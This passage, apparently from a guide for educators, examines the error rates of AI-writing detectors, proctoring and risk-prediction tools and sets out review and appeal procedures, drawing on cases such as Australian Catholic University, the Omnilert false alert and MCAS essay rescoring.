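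However, detectors trained on similar text tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose the second detector flags 152 of the 160 cheats and, because it repeats many of the first one's errors, 343 of the 490 innocent students. Only 31% of the students flagged by both would then have cheated, up from 25% with the first detector alone.

AI-writing detectors can make the same errors much more often than chance would predict. In 2023, Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for TOEFL, an English-language test. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays. If their errors had been independent, all seven would have wrongly flagged about three of the same essays at most. *Who Wrote This?* reports that all seven flagged 18.

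Newer commercial detectors also respond to some of the same features. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) ran Pangram and GPTZero on abstracts of academic papers. Both products gave higher scores to texts with more long words and academic vocabulary. Among abstracts from 2023 to 2025, Pangram flagged 27% of those in theology and 2% of those in chemistry, while GPTZero flagged 15% and 1%. Theologians may use AI more than chemists do, so some of these flags may be correct. But if a theology student's formal prose misleads one product, it may mislead the other too.

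A university that uses a second AI detector to check the first would need to know how often the second repeats the first one's mistakes on work that students are known to have written themselves. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), Pangram and GPTZero gave matching verdicts on 88% of 1,000 articles, but overall agreement doesn't measure shared mistakes, because two accurate detectors would also agree.

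A second flag on the same student can be wrong for the same reason as the first. If her writing style triggers the detector once, it will probably do so again, and an integrity officer could mistake the repeated error for a pattern of cheating.

### How accurate current writing detectors are

The best commercial detectors now wrongly flag very little ordinary human writing. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) tested two of them on applications to an American master's programme in public policy. Some applicants submitted their essays before ChatGPT was available, so any flag on those essays was almost certainly wrong. GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 0.8% of these applicants, and Pangram from 0.3%. The researchers found no higher rate among international applicants or those who had taken an English test.

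Those low rates depend on strict settings. Isley and colleagues counted an essay as flagged only if it was labelled "AI" and, for GPTZero, only if the label also came with high confidence. When they included "mixed" labels and lower confidence, GPTZero's false-positive rate per essay rose about tenfold. A university that acts on every "mixed" label from GPTZero therefore can't rely on the 0.8% rate.

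Other independent tests also show that the choice of product matters. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) found that, of the products they tested, only Pangram could keep false positives to 0.5% without losing accuracy. Open-source alternatives misclassified up to 78% of human text. Epoch AI, a research institute, tested three commercial detectors on 495 human passages. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none, and Originality.ai flagged 19 (3.8%), according to The Decoder. A detector that flags none of 495 passages could still have a false-positive rate of about 0.6%, which would mean 60 false flags among 10,000 honest essays.

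Free tools can be far worse for second-language writers. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 publicly available detectors on manuscripts by non-native speakers, before and after professional human editing. On manuscripts from before ChatGPT, the detectors' false-positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%. Editing lowered one detector's rate from 17% to 8% and raised another's from 25% to 32%. One of the researchers works for the editing company that supplied the manuscripts. A lecturer can easily paste an essay into one of these tools, though they are not the commercial products that most universities buy.

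The findings on second-language writers therefore differ greatly between detectors. The 61.3% figure from 2023 is out of date for the best products, and Turnitin has reported that its detector treats native and non-native writers differently only in texts under 300 words. For autistic students, *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) notes that the evidence of similar misreadings is still anecdotal. None of the evaluations by Isley, Jabarian, Epoch AI, Karr or Park and their colleagues included Turnitin, so a university that uses it can't assume their error rates apply. Results for the same product also vary. Qazinform's *AI detectors wrongly flag human writing, raising concerns for universities*, which summarises an analysis in Nature, mentions a 2025 study in which GPTZero flagged about 16% of human essays. A university can test its detector on essays its students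 submitted before late 2022.

#### Edited and disguised text

Detectors do much worse at separating permitted help from cheating. Karr and colleagues had an AI model rewrite abstracts from 2013 to 2015 to improve the prose. Two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, had flagged none of the originals, but Pangram flagged 64% of the rewritten versions and GPTZero flagged 38%. For abstracts from 2023 to 2025, the figures were 80% and 49%. The prompt asked for more than corrected grammar, so a strict university might call this misconduct. But if a course allows students to polish their own drafts with AI, all of these flags would be on permitted work.

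The researchers then ran the AI texts through a "humanizer", a program that rewrites text so that detectors miss it. Afterwards, each detector flagged no more than 4% of them. Detectors may therefore be more likely to flag a student who openly uses AI to tidy her own argument than one who generates a whole paper and disguises it. The researchers used published abstracts and one humanizer, and they didn't check whether the disguised texts still made sense.

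### How people judge suspected work

Isley and colleagues also tested whether staff could recognise AI writing without a detector. Five admissions officers rated up to 100 essays each, half of them AI-written according to GPTZero. Given one AI essay and one human essay, an officer would pick the AI one about 70% of the time. The published figures imply that officers suspected roughly 72% of the AI essays and 33% of the human ones. At those rates, if only a tenth of essays were AI-written, about four in five suspected essays would be human-written. Experience may help. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) found that frequent users recognise AI text accurately.

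The officers also gave lower quality ratings to essays they suspected, even after the researchers accounted for measured quality. In real admissions rounds, the office used no detector and had no misconduct process, but it admitted applicants with AI-written essays somewhat less often than similar applicants. Unmeasured differences between applicants could explain part of that gap. Staff without a detector can still act on suspicion without giving the student a chance to respond.

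In a small, older test of proctoring by Bergmans and colleagues, thirty computer science students took a mock exam at a Dutch university. The researchers asked six of them to cheat and five others to act nervously. Based on its suspicion levels, Proctorio missed all six cheats but didn't wrongly flag any honest students. Staff who checked the recordings caught one cheat and wrongly suspected one honest student.

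The staff didn't know who was cheating, but they could see the software's output. They watched a recording in full only if its suspicion level was above 30, and just spot-checked those at 20 or lower. They found whole recordings so boring that everyone switched to clicking on the highlighted moments. Reviewers with this form of automation bias can dismiss a false flag, but they are unlikely to find cheating that the software missed.

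Proctorio missed all six cheats, but six are too few to show that it never works. Its true detection rate could still be as high as about 46%. The cheats were also unusually skilled, and several hid their activity with a virtual machine, a simulated second computer.

None of these studies gave staff both correct and incorrect misconduct flags and measured how much the flags changed their verdicts. The experiments on wrong scores give reason to expect that flags would change them.

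### The Australian Catholic University case

The best-documented account of what happens when staff rely on flags comes from the Australian Catholic University (ACU). Drawing on internal documents, Bergin (2025) reported in *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (ABC News) that ACU recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. Tania Broadley, a deputy vice-chancellor, called the figures "substantially overstated" but did not give corrected figures. She said the university had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigation.

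Australian Catholic University's guidance told staff that a Turnitin flag could not be the only evidence for an allegation. A later notice said that the university's integrity team would dismiss cases with no other evidence, and Broadley said the team did so immediately. But emails and documents obtained by the ABC indicated that the university had regularly relied on the Turnitin report alone.

A report labelled 84% of one paramedic student's essay as AI-written. When he asked for more evidence, the university sent him another copy of the essay without the highlighting. He produced dozens of pages to show that the work was his. Integrity officers also asked students for handwritten notes and internet search histories, though Broadley said this practice had ended. Students told the ABC that they had to prove their innocence, often to staff who knew little about their degrees.

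The university took six months to clear a nursing student named Madeleine. During that time, her transcript read "results withheld", and she believes this was partly why she didn't get a graduate job. The university told another student that ten weeks was within the time allowed for issuing an infringement, and cited high volumes and too few staff. Broadley acknowledged that investigations had been too slow and said the university regretted the effect on some students.

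In March 2025, Australian Catholic University (2025) announced a pilot to turn off Turnitin's AI indicator. Bergin reports that the university had known of problems with the tool for more than a year. Lecturers could still refer suspected AI use, but had to supply other evidence. The university also introduced training on the ethical use of AI for staff and students. That September, students were still complaining on social media about accusations.

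The case shows the weakness of a rule that applies only at the end of the process, because a student whose case the university eventually dismisses has already been accused and may have lost a job while waiting. Staff need to check for other evidence before anyone writes to the student. The case doesn't establish Turnitin's false-positive rate, because the outcome of a referral doesn't prove whether the student cheated.

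Something similar may have happened at the University of Melbourne. Its student union's advocacy service told Farrago, the student magazine, that staff had made many allegations based on the Turnitin score alone after the tool was introduced in 2023, although the university requires them to consider additional evidence. The service said training and policy reforms in 2025 had improved matters.

### A procedure for handling a flag

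Someone should first review the work without seeing the flag. If the lecturer has already opened the AI report, a colleague who knows the subject can read the essay with the percentage and highlighting removed. Mixing it with two or three unflagged essays from the same class keeps the colleague from assuming it is suspicious. She should note specific problems, such as a source that doesn't exist, and avoid guessing who wrote it. For a proctoring flag, the reviewer should watch the minutes before and after the alert, as well as some randomly chosen recordings without flags.

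The lecturer or integrity officer then looks for corroborating evidence, which must go beyond the style of the prose. The possible signs of AI use listed in ACU's guidance vary in strength. An invented reference or quotation is strong evidence that something went wrong, and anyone can check it. A very short editing time is weaker, because the student may have drafted the essay in another program. An absence of typing errors is almost worthless, because spell-checkers are so common. A lecturer's feeling that the essay "sounds like ChatGPT" may rest on the same polished phrasing that triggered the detector, so it shouldn't count as a second piece of evidence. If nothing else turns up, the officer should close the case without making an accusation and leave the student's results alone.

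If there is corroborating evidence, a member of staff who knows the subject should talk to the student. MinterEllison's *AI in academic investigations*, a law firm's guide, advises universities to tell students the case against them, explain how the university used AI tools, let students challenge the output and give them time to prepare. This takes some effort with Turnitin because students at some universities, such as Melbourne, can't see the percentage or the highlighted report themselves. The interviewer can ask why the student chose a source or how her argument changed. Drafts and version histories can help to clear her, but their absence doesn't prove she cheated, and neither does a hesitant answer if she is anxious or speaking her second language.

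Someone other than the lecturer who raised the case should decide it, because the lecturer already suspects the student and may look for reasons to confirm that suspicion. The decision-maker should read the corroborating evidence and the student's reply before seeing the detector's percentage, if she needs to see it at all. The university has to prove the allegation, so she should dismiss the case if the evidence is inconclusive.

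She then records a reason that would support the decision even without the flag. "Turnitin 84%, student unable to prove authorship" fails this test. An acceptable reason would be "Three of the eleven references do not exist, and the student could not say where she found them." That evidence may prove careless research and invented sources more clearly than AI use, and the finding should state only what the evidence proves. The institution should record dismissed cases in the same way, so that it can calculate what share of flags are upheld on review and an appeal panel can see how each decision was made.

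An institution should set aside staff time for this procedure before it switches a tool on. If the first two steps take 30 minutes per case, the 650 flags in the proctoring example would take 325 hours. At a 1% false-positive rate, there would be 258 flags, which would take 129 hours. An institution without that much time should raise the threshold for flags or review a random selection of them. If it keeps every flag and shortens the review, staff will end up deciding cases by the percentage.

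### Keeping the flags or switching them off

A flag with a positive predictive value of 25% is poor evidence against a student, but it is a good way to choose which recordings a proctor should watch. In the proctoring example, the 650 flagged sittings contain 160 of the 200 cheats, whereas 650 sittings chosen at random would contain about 13. Flags are this useful only if the software detects 80% of cheating, which the Dutch experiment gives reason to doubt.

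Proctoring may also deter cheating. Bergmans and colleagues cite a study of two online courses in which scores fell by 10% to 20% after the university introduced web-based proctoring. The drop is probably due to less cheating, though anxiety about the camera could explain some of it. Bergmans and colleagues compare proctoring to a placebo, since it works largely because students believe it might catch them. In *Educators' Perspectives of Using (or Not Using) Online Exam Proctoring* (2023), 11 of 26 teachers who used proctoring agreed that it reduced cheating and 11 disagreed. A testing body could try the alternative that Bergmans and colleagues suggest, in which a person watches a small group live and the system records nothing.

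The University of Melbourne defends its use of the detector in *Turnitin’s AI writing detection tool*, arguing that critics often have poor free tools in mind and wrongly assume that high scores lead automatically to allegations. The argument has some merit. The best detectors produce fewer false accusations than admissions officers' unaided judgment would, so switching a detector off could expose students to less accurate suspicions.

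One argument for switching off AI-writing detectors is that they make mistakes. Cape Times (2025) reported that the University of Cape Town was discontinuing them because they can produce both false positives and false negatives. According to The Straits Times' *Grappling with homework scams, US universities shun AI detectors*, a growing number of American universities, including Yale and Cornell, have banned or discouraged their use as primary evidence. Two other objections would remain even if detectors were more accurate. A plagiarism checker can show the source a student copied, but an AI detector gives the student nothing comparable to examine or rebut. Students who want to cheat can also use a humanizer to disguise AI-written text.

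Whether to use an AI detector should depend on the assignment. Where students may use AI to edit their work, the detector should be off, because it can't reliably tell editing from ghostwriting. Where the rules ban AI completely, a university can reasonably use a detector to choose essays for a closer look, if the university has tested it on its own students' older work and has enough staff to follow the whole procedure. For marks that count heavily towards a degree, a supervised exam or a conversation about the essay gives better evidence of what the student can do.

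A school teacher working alone usually has no one else to decide what to do about a flag. She can still respond by asking the student how the draft is going, without imposing a penalty, and by having everyone write the next piece in class.

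## Checking generated feedback, reports and risk predictions

A lecturer who doubts an AI-writing flag can close the case and leave the student's results alone. But when a teacher asks an AI to write a complete progress report for parents, she has to decide whether each sentence is true and whether the whole report gives a fair picture of the child.

Suppose a special-education teacher pastes her notes on nine-year-old Daniel into a chatbot and gets this draft: "Daniel has made steady progress in reading this year, rising from 62 to 81 words a minute. He responds well to small-group sessions and works cooperatively with classmates. He will continue with two sessions a week." The reading figures are correct for September and January, but the draft leaves out that he read only 78 words a minute in March. It also leaves out that the school held only six of his twenty planned sessions between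 January and March because nobody covered for an assistant on leave.

### Why prose is harder to check than a score

A scorer can see a wrong score and compare it with the essay, but nothing in Daniel's draft shows that the March result is missing. If his teacher checks the two reading speeds against her records, she will find both correct and may approve a report that misleads his parents.

AI-drafted feedback can also leave out whole kinds of comment. In *From Sentence-Corrections to Deeper Dialogue*, Mah, Tan and colleagues identified feedback practices that highly skilled teachers used on student writing but language models did not. Correcting the AI's comments won't add these practices, so the teacher has to think of them herself.

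Readers tend to assume that the writer of a fluent text knows the subject. When a teacher writes that a student works cooperatively with classmates, she has usually watched him do it. A language model can produce the same sentence because it is common in school reports, even if the teacher's notes contain nothing about his classmates.

People who edit a draft usually keep its framing. Daniel's teacher might find "steady progress" too generous and change it to "some progress". The report would still be about progress, when it should mainly be about the missed sessions. This resembles anchoring but is harder to measure, because no one can calculate how far an edited paragraph is from the draft.

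Summaries cause similar problems when teachers read them instead of the original material. *AI as a Teaching Partner* (Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues, 2025) describes a seven-week pilot in which 21 teachers used a platform that collected the most common questions from students' conversations with an AI. Teachers reported that this saved them hours of scanning, but a list of common questions can leave out a misunderstanding that only one student has. The findings rest on usage logs and teachers' own accounts, and four of the nine authors worked for the vendor.

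### The FeedbackWriter trial

The strongest evidence that AI suggestions can improve a person's feedback comes from a randomised trial at the University of Michigan. Lu, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions*, tested the tool FeedbackWriter in an introductory economics course with 354 students and 11 teaching assistants. Students wrote two essays and revised each after receiving comments. For the first essay, some teaching assistants used FeedbackWriter while the rest used a matching screen without AI suggestions, and the groups swapped for the second essay.

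FeedbackWriter divides the review of each essay into about 35 rubric items. For each item, the language model GPT-4o highlights relevant sentences, assesses whether the essay meets the requirement and drafts a comment. The teaching assistant also sees a comment that instructors approved in earlier semesters. The final comment box stays empty until she inserts one of these comments or writes her own. The list makes omissions easier to notice because an assistant who works through it reaches every item, including those the student never mentioned.

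| Average | With AI suggestions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | 47% | 50% |
| Final draft | 69% | 67% |
| Improvement (before rounding the drafts) | 23 points | 17 points |
| Length of feedback | 286 words | 157 words |
| Quiz after revision | 59% | 56% |

After adjusting for the first draft and other differences, Lu and colleagues estimated that AI suggestions raised the final score by five percentage points, or about two more rubric items. They describe this as an effect size of 0.50, roughly enough to move a student from the 50th to the 70th percentile. That seems generous. Final scores had a standard deviation of 17 points, so a five-point gain would move a median student to about the 62nd percentile of the class.

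#### How the assistants used the suggestions

Assistants used the tool to write 6,121 comments on 703 drafts. About 51% of the comments came from AI suggestions and 22% from earlier semesters. Assistants edited 806 comments after inserting them and reversed 11% of the AI's judgements about whether an essay met a rubric item.

Reversals fell from about 4.6 per draft on the first assignment to 0.7 on the second. Lu and colleagues credit clearer rubrics, which they had refined with the instructors. Growing complacency probably does not explain the drop, because different assistants used the tool on each assignment.

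Many edits made a vague comment more specific. When a student wrote "substitutes" where the rubric required "substitutes in consumption", one assistant added the question "What kind of substitutes are they?" When a student had misunderstood a whole concept, some assistants replaced several AI comments with a single broader one. This takes more independence than correcting a word, because the assistant has to stop following the draft's item-by-item structure.

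In interviews, assistants said they judged each item themselves before using the AI as a second opinion. They also found its mistakes predictable because it tended to be too strict. Several preferred this to leniency because they could easily dismiss an unfounded criticism but might not recheck something the AI had approved.

Strictness does less harm in comments on a draft than in a grade, because an unnecessary comment wastes some of a student's time, while a harsh mark can stay on her record. In the Greek experiment, teachers corrected harsh marks less fully when they believed an AI had given them.

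#### How much the trial supports

The main weakness is that the researchers scored the revisions with the same AI process that FeedbackWriter used to judge the essays. If that process wrongly treats an item as missing, the student may get a comment about it and add the wording the AI looks for. The score would then rise even if a human marker saw no improvement. An expert who assessed 60 essays agreed with about 85% of the AI's judgements, which gives the scores some support but doesn't rule out this bias.

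The expert's figures also suggest that assistants missed some errors. If the AI was wrong on about 15% of items and assistants reversed 11% of its judgements, they left at least four wrong judgements in every hundred, even if every reversal was correct. This estimate is approximate because the expert's sample included essays from both groups.

Whole course sections switched between conditions together, so the trial had 11 independent groups of students, not 354. The result is probably less certain than the published p-value (below 0.001) implies. Quiz scores showed no significant difference in learning, but that analysis adjusted for final-draft quality, which would hide any learning that came from making better revisions.

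Lu and colleagues compared AI-assisted feedback with human feedback, but no group received the AI's comments without review, so the trial can't show how much the assistants' checking improved them. Using the AI didn't save the assistants any time. These assistants had earned top grades in the course, taken a semester of training and met weekly to agree on standards, so a school that buys a similar tool may not get the same benefit.

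### Differences that one report cannot show

A Michigan assistant could compare each of the AI's comments with the essay, but she couldn't see whether the AI would have commented differently if it had been told the essay had a different author.

In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) at Stanford asked four language models for feedback on 600 persuasive essays by 13- and 14-year-olds. They requested feedback on each essay first with no description of the writer and then with one added, such as "The student is Black / African American" or "The student is unmotivated to succeed in this class." They then looked for words that appeared significantly more often under one description than another.

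According to The Hechinger Report, AI models gave more praise and encouragement on essays attributed to Black students. They corrected grammar more in essays attributed to Hispanic students or English learners, while feedback for white students more often dealt with argument and evidence. The models used more affectionate language for girls. *AI Changes Its Feedback on Students’ Writing When It Knows Their Race* (Sparks, 2026) describes feedback for an English learner that corrected the spelling of "technology" and a lower-case "I", whereas feedback given without a description of the student suggested adding evidence.

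A teacher would have no reason to reject either of those comments, because a spelling correction can be accurate and useful. But one group of students may receive less help with their arguments, and a teacher can see this only by comparing many pieces of feedback.

Tan advises teachers to review AI feedback before passing it on. A teacher who does so would catch one comment that Sparks quotes, about how community service could benefit "girls like us", but would not notice if the feedback left out a comment about evidence.

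The study measured the language of the feedback, not how much students learned from it. Some adaptation may be justified, since a student with a learning disability might benefit from shorter comments. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo and two versions of Meta's Llama, and newer models may behave differently. When the researchers supplied only a name, such as Lakisha or Juan, the effects were smaller and less consistent. The words associated with race and gender varied considerably between the two essay topics. A school therefore has good reason to test its own tool, but can't assume it will show the same pattern.

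Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews technology for families and schools, reported a related problem in its 2025 risk assessment of AI teacher assistants (tools for planning lessons and drafting documents). Its testers asked for behaviour intervention plans, which set out how staff should respond to a student's disruptive behaviour, and varied the student's name. Plans for names typical of Black students differed from those for names typical of white students, but the testers could see this only by comparing many plans. The assessment was not peer-reviewed, but such differences could do more harm than differences in essay comments, because staff may use a plan to decide whether to calm or punish a student.

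### The comparison check

A school can look for these differences by giving the AI the same work several times and changing only the description of the student. A district or digital-learning lead should do this, since a single teacher rarely has enough time or essays. The lead can use old essays with the real names removed.

Suppose she runs 40 essays through the tool twice, once with no description of the student and once with "The student is an English language learner." A colleague who can't see the descriptions records whether each set of feedback comments on argument or evidence. The feedback does so for 34 essays without the description and 24 with it, because the comments disappear for 12 essays and appear for two others.

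Some of these changes will be random, but if the description had no effect, comments should appear about as often as they disappear. A split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would happen by chance about once in 77 checks, so the school should investigate the tool before teachers use it with English learners.

Tan and colleagues needed about 300 essays before their lists of distinctive words became stable. A school that chooses one yes-or-no question in advance can use fewer essays, but it will detect only large differences. For behaviour plans, the lead could describe the same incident with different student names and count how many plans recommend a punishment.

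If the check finds a difference, the simplest remedy is to leave the description out. Katrina Sacurom, a Texas teacher interviewed by Sparks, gives her AI writing coach a rubric and a specific goal, such as moving a student from three sentences to five, and leaves out other background information. This won't always be enough, because a school platform may supply student data automatically and a model can sometimes infer a student's background from the writing. Researchers use this kind of check to find bias, but none of the studies here tested whether using it in schools leads to fairer feedback.

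### What a dropout-risk label means

A counsellor can't check a risk prediction against a record, because the predicted event hasn't happened yet. Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) ran from 2012 to 2023 and estimated each middle-school student's chance of finishing high school on time. It used more than 40 pieces of information, including test scores, race and family income. Counsellors used its labels of low, moderate or high risk mainly to decide which new high-school students to look at first.

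*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) studied about 215,000 students and found that DEWS ranked them reasonably well. Applying the paper's rounded figures to 10,000 students shows roughly what each label meant.

| Label | Students | Graduated on time | Did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 8,300 | 97% | about 250 |
| Moderate risk | 600 | 83% | about 100 |
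| High risk | 1,100 | just under 70% | about 330 or more |

A counsellor who assumes that a student labelled high-risk will drop out is wrong about two times in three. As with cheating flags, the base rate matters, because most Wisconsin students graduate. Ignoring the label would also be a mistake, since students labelled high-risk failed to graduate on time about ten times as often as those labelled low-risk. But a school that looked only at the high-risk list would miss roughly a third of the students who didn't graduate on time, because they were labelled low-risk.

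Some students in the high-risk group may have graduated because the warning led their schools to help them. This probably explains only a small share of the graduations, given the modest effect that Perdomo and colleagues estimated.

Read as probabilities, the underlying scores also consistently understated students' chances of graduating on time. An actual on-time graduation rate of 80% corresponded to scores of around 0.35 for White students and around 0.6 for non-White students. Staff who helped the lowest-scoring students first would therefore have reached White students before non-White students who were equally at risk.

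#### Whether the labels helped

Perdomo and colleagues estimated the effect of a risk label by comparing students whose scores fell just on either side of a cut-off. These students were very similar, so a difference in their graduation rates should mostly reflect the label. Being labelled high rather than moderate risk appeared to raise on-time graduation by 4.8 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −2.0 to 11.6, so the labels may have helped a good deal or not at all. Perdomo and colleagues also cite a randomised trial of early-warning systems in 73 schools, which found slightly less chronic absence after a year but no effect on suspensions or low grades.

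One possible reason is that schools didn't know what to do with the labels. The state education department offered training and advised schools to start with high-risk students, but *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that schools had no prescriptive guidance on how to act on the scores, and that nobody systematically recorded the help students received. *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* (2023) points out more generally that predicting a student's performance doesn't improve it unless someone acts, for example by providing tutoring.

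Perdomo and colleagues also question whether schools need individual scores. They calculated that Wisconsin could choose which students to help just as effectively using only information about their schools and districts. Five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that this approach was also "much more actionable". The researchers warn that the finding may not hold in places with very different populations, such as New York City.

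A counsellor who receives individual labels can use them to choose whose records to open first. She should then look at current attendance and grades, talk to the student and write down what help he needs. She should also open some low-risk students' records and note what help each student receives. These steps are reasonable, but the Wisconsin study didn't test them.

### A routine for a draft plan or report

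Daniel's teacher should begin before she opens the AI's draft. The table gives the steps in order and the evidence for each.

| Step | What Daniel's teacher does | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Write the key judgement | Writes: "Reading has stalled since January. He needs the missed sessions back." | Tested on other tasks, where cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance |
| List what the document must cover | Lists the latest result, sessions held, progress towards each goal and other staff's reports | FeedbackWriter's rubric list was part of a successful package, but nobody tested it alone |
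| Trace each factual claim to a dated record | Finds records for 62 and 81, but none for "works cooperatively with classmates", and deletes that claim | Reasonable, untested |
| Mark what is missing | Adds the March result and the 14 sessions that didn't happen | Reasonable, untested as a separate step |
| Compare the draft's main message with her own | Rewrites the opening, because "steady progress" contradicts her judgement and the record | Reasonable, untested |
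| Sign for it | Adds her name, the date and the records she checked | Accountability appears to affect automation bias, but nobody here tested a signature |

The first step works only if her judgement comes from Daniel's records and what she has seen in class. If she writes it from memory and forgets the March result, her judgement may match the draft and give her false confidence. If her judgement and the draft differ, she needs to go back to the records, because the draft may be right.

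A special-education plan needs a stricter check. In the United States, an individualized education program, or IEP, is a legal document that commits a school to specific support for a student with a disability. The people responsible for the plan, including the parents, should agree on the student's needs before anyone generates a draft. The reviewer then traces every goal to an assessment and every service to that agreement. If the draft includes "two 30-minute sessions a week" and nobody decided on that amount, the reviewer should remove it and ask the team, even if it sounds sensible.

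Signing a report can become as automatic as accepting a whole class's scores at once. Asking the teacher to name the records she used makes it harder to sign without checking, and lets a colleague repeat the check if a parent questions the report.

If a report contains 12 factual claims and each takes a minute to trace, tracing the claims in 25 reports will take a teacher five hours, before she has looked for omissions. If checking the reports takes longer than writing them would, she should write them herself. She may still want to use the list of required contents, because several Michigan assistants who worked without AI later found they had missed mistakes in students' first drafts.

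## Writing the override, escalation and appeal procedure

Daniel's teacher can correct his report by rewriting it, because his parents haven't seen it yet. On a state test, a wrong score may already have reached the school, and the same fault may have affected students in other districts. A school or testing body therefore needs written rules for three levels of action: a reviewer overrides one output, a reviewer escalates a pattern of errors to someone who can investigate it, or a student, parent or school challenges a result.

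The essay about Mill Street could lead to an override, an escalation or an appeal. A scorer who changes the AI's 3 to a 5 overrides it. If she then notices that the AI missed answers to opposing views in four more essays, she should escalate, because the AI probably made the same error on other scorers' essays. If nobody notices that the 3 is wrong, the student receives it and someone has to appeal by asking for a rescore.

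### Overriding one output

The person who reads the essay should be able to change the score immediately, based only on the essay and the rubric. She doesn't need to work out why the AI was wrong. The system should keep the AI's score next to hers so that someone can later look for the same error in other essays.

It is harder to decide whether she should have to give a reason. Requiring reasons only for overrides would probably discourage both necessary and unnecessary changes, as having to type corrections did in the annotation experiment. Requiring them only for acceptances could lead reviewers to change scores that were right. Requiring a reason every time treats both choices equally, but at 20 seconds each, reasons for 200 essays take more than an hour. A tired scorer will soon start pasting in the same phrase.

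A school can instead have the software ask for a reason after a random tenth of decisions, chosen once the reviewer has saved her score. In a batch of 200, she would write 20 short explanations, and she couldn't avoid them by agreeing with the AI. If she scores each row of the rubric without seeing the AI's score, she doesn't need to explain most disagreements, because the rows show where the two scores differ. She should always give a written reason for decisions with serious consequences, whether or not she agrees with the AI.

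Reason codes, a short list of standard explanations, make overrides easier to count and compare. None of the experiments described so far tested them, but a testing body could start with five.

| Code | Example | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Missed evidence | The AI gave 0 for an opposing view that the student answers | The scoring manager checks other answers to the same question |
| Rubric misapplied | The AI took off points for spelling, which the rubric doesn't assess | The manager checks the same rubric row in other essays |
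| Unusual response | The student wrote the argument as a dialogue | The manager considers sending such responses to people |
| Technical fault | A complete essay got 0, or a page is missing | The reviewer escalates it the same day |
| Close judgement | The AI gave 3, the scorer gave 4, and both are defensible | Nothing, unless it becomes common |

The last code keeps ordinary disagreement out of the count of AI errors. Without it, a manager might try to fix an engine that differs from her scorers no more than they differ from each other.

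### A second signature for harsh outcomes

A school may want two people to agree before a student fails a course or loses a place. Suppose 50 students get a failing score but deserved to pass. If the first reviewer corrects 70% of those errors, 15 remain. A second, equally good reviewer who works independently would leave four or five. But if she sees the first reviewer's signature and corrects only 20% of the remaining errors, 12 students still fail. Even independent reviewers may do worse than this calculation implies, because errors that one good reader misses tend to be hard to find.

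The second reviewer should therefore score the work before learning the first reviewer's decision. The rule may also lead the first reviewer to read less carefully because someone else will check, or to pass a borderline student to avoid the extra step. Sending a random sample of passes for a second reading as well makes both problems easier to detect. In misconduct cases, the separate decision-maker already provides the second judgement.

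### When a correction doesn't reach everyone

An override protects a student only if the people who act on the original output learn about it. In October 2025, Omnilert, software that searches school camera images for firearms, issued a false gun alert at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. One student, 16-year-old Taki Allen, had been holding a bag of Doritos. Staff cancelled the alert, but armed police still detained him and three other students.

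Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives this sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues the alert |
| 7:05 to 7:06 | Two school safety officials and a police representative review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 | The first police officer arrives |

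There is strong evidence that officials cancelled the alert before the search. CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system that mistook Doritos bag* puts the cancellation after the search. But according to IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police*, the students and the school system they are suing agree that officials cancelled the alert within about two minutes.

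Accounts differ on whether the principal missed the cancellation or overrode it. Maryland's inspector general for education found that she missed it. The Baltimore Banner reports that she opened a link in a text message, watched the video and enlarged the image. The inspector general noted that someone zooming in on a phone could overlook the second text, which cancelled the alert. The principal said she noticed that text only after speaking to police. In WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips*, the students' lawyer says she overrode the cancellation. The courts have not ruled on the claims.

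The superintendent defended the system by pointing out that people have to verify its alerts. In this case, the assigned reviewers did so correctly and quickly. But fifteen people received the alert, and the school system says that most administrators get such messages only "for awareness purposes". The principal therefore had an alarming picture but no defined part in the decision. The inspector general reported that fewer than 1% of the thousands of alerts since 2023 had required anyone to notify the police. That gave the principal good reason to check with the safety office first.

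A cancellation should change the original alert, so that anyone who opens the old link sees "Cancelled at 7:06" above the picture. People with no role in the decision should hear about an alert only after someone validates it. Omnilert said that "a canceled alert must stay canceled", but reviewers can wrongly dismiss a real gun, so anyone with new information needs a way to reopen the case through the officials who closed it. Those officials also need a direct line to the police dispatcher. WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports that the inspector general found the school system loses control of an alert once police are involved.

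If a scorer at a testing body corrects a student's score after the school has downloaded its results, the school may still use the original score to put the student in a remedial class. The procedure should name everyone who received the original result and make someone responsible for confirming that they received the correction.

### Escalating a pattern: the Massachusetts essays

In mid-July 2025, a teacher at Reilly Elementary School in Lowell, Massachusetts, noticed that some students' scores on the state test, MCAS, didn't match their essays. The teacher told the principal and district leaders. Wendy Crocker-Roberge, an assistant superintendent, reread three of the essays. She thought two of the scores were off by one and two points, and she gave the third essay, which had received a 0, a 6 out of 7.

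The state education department blamed a temporary technical issue, according to *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap*, a 2025 article on Boston.com. The testing contractor, Cognia, investigated and had the affected essays rescored, about 1,400 of 750,000. The department said the problem was resolved in early August, about three weeks after the teacher's report. Families usually get full score reports in the fall, so most of the wrong scores probably never reached them.

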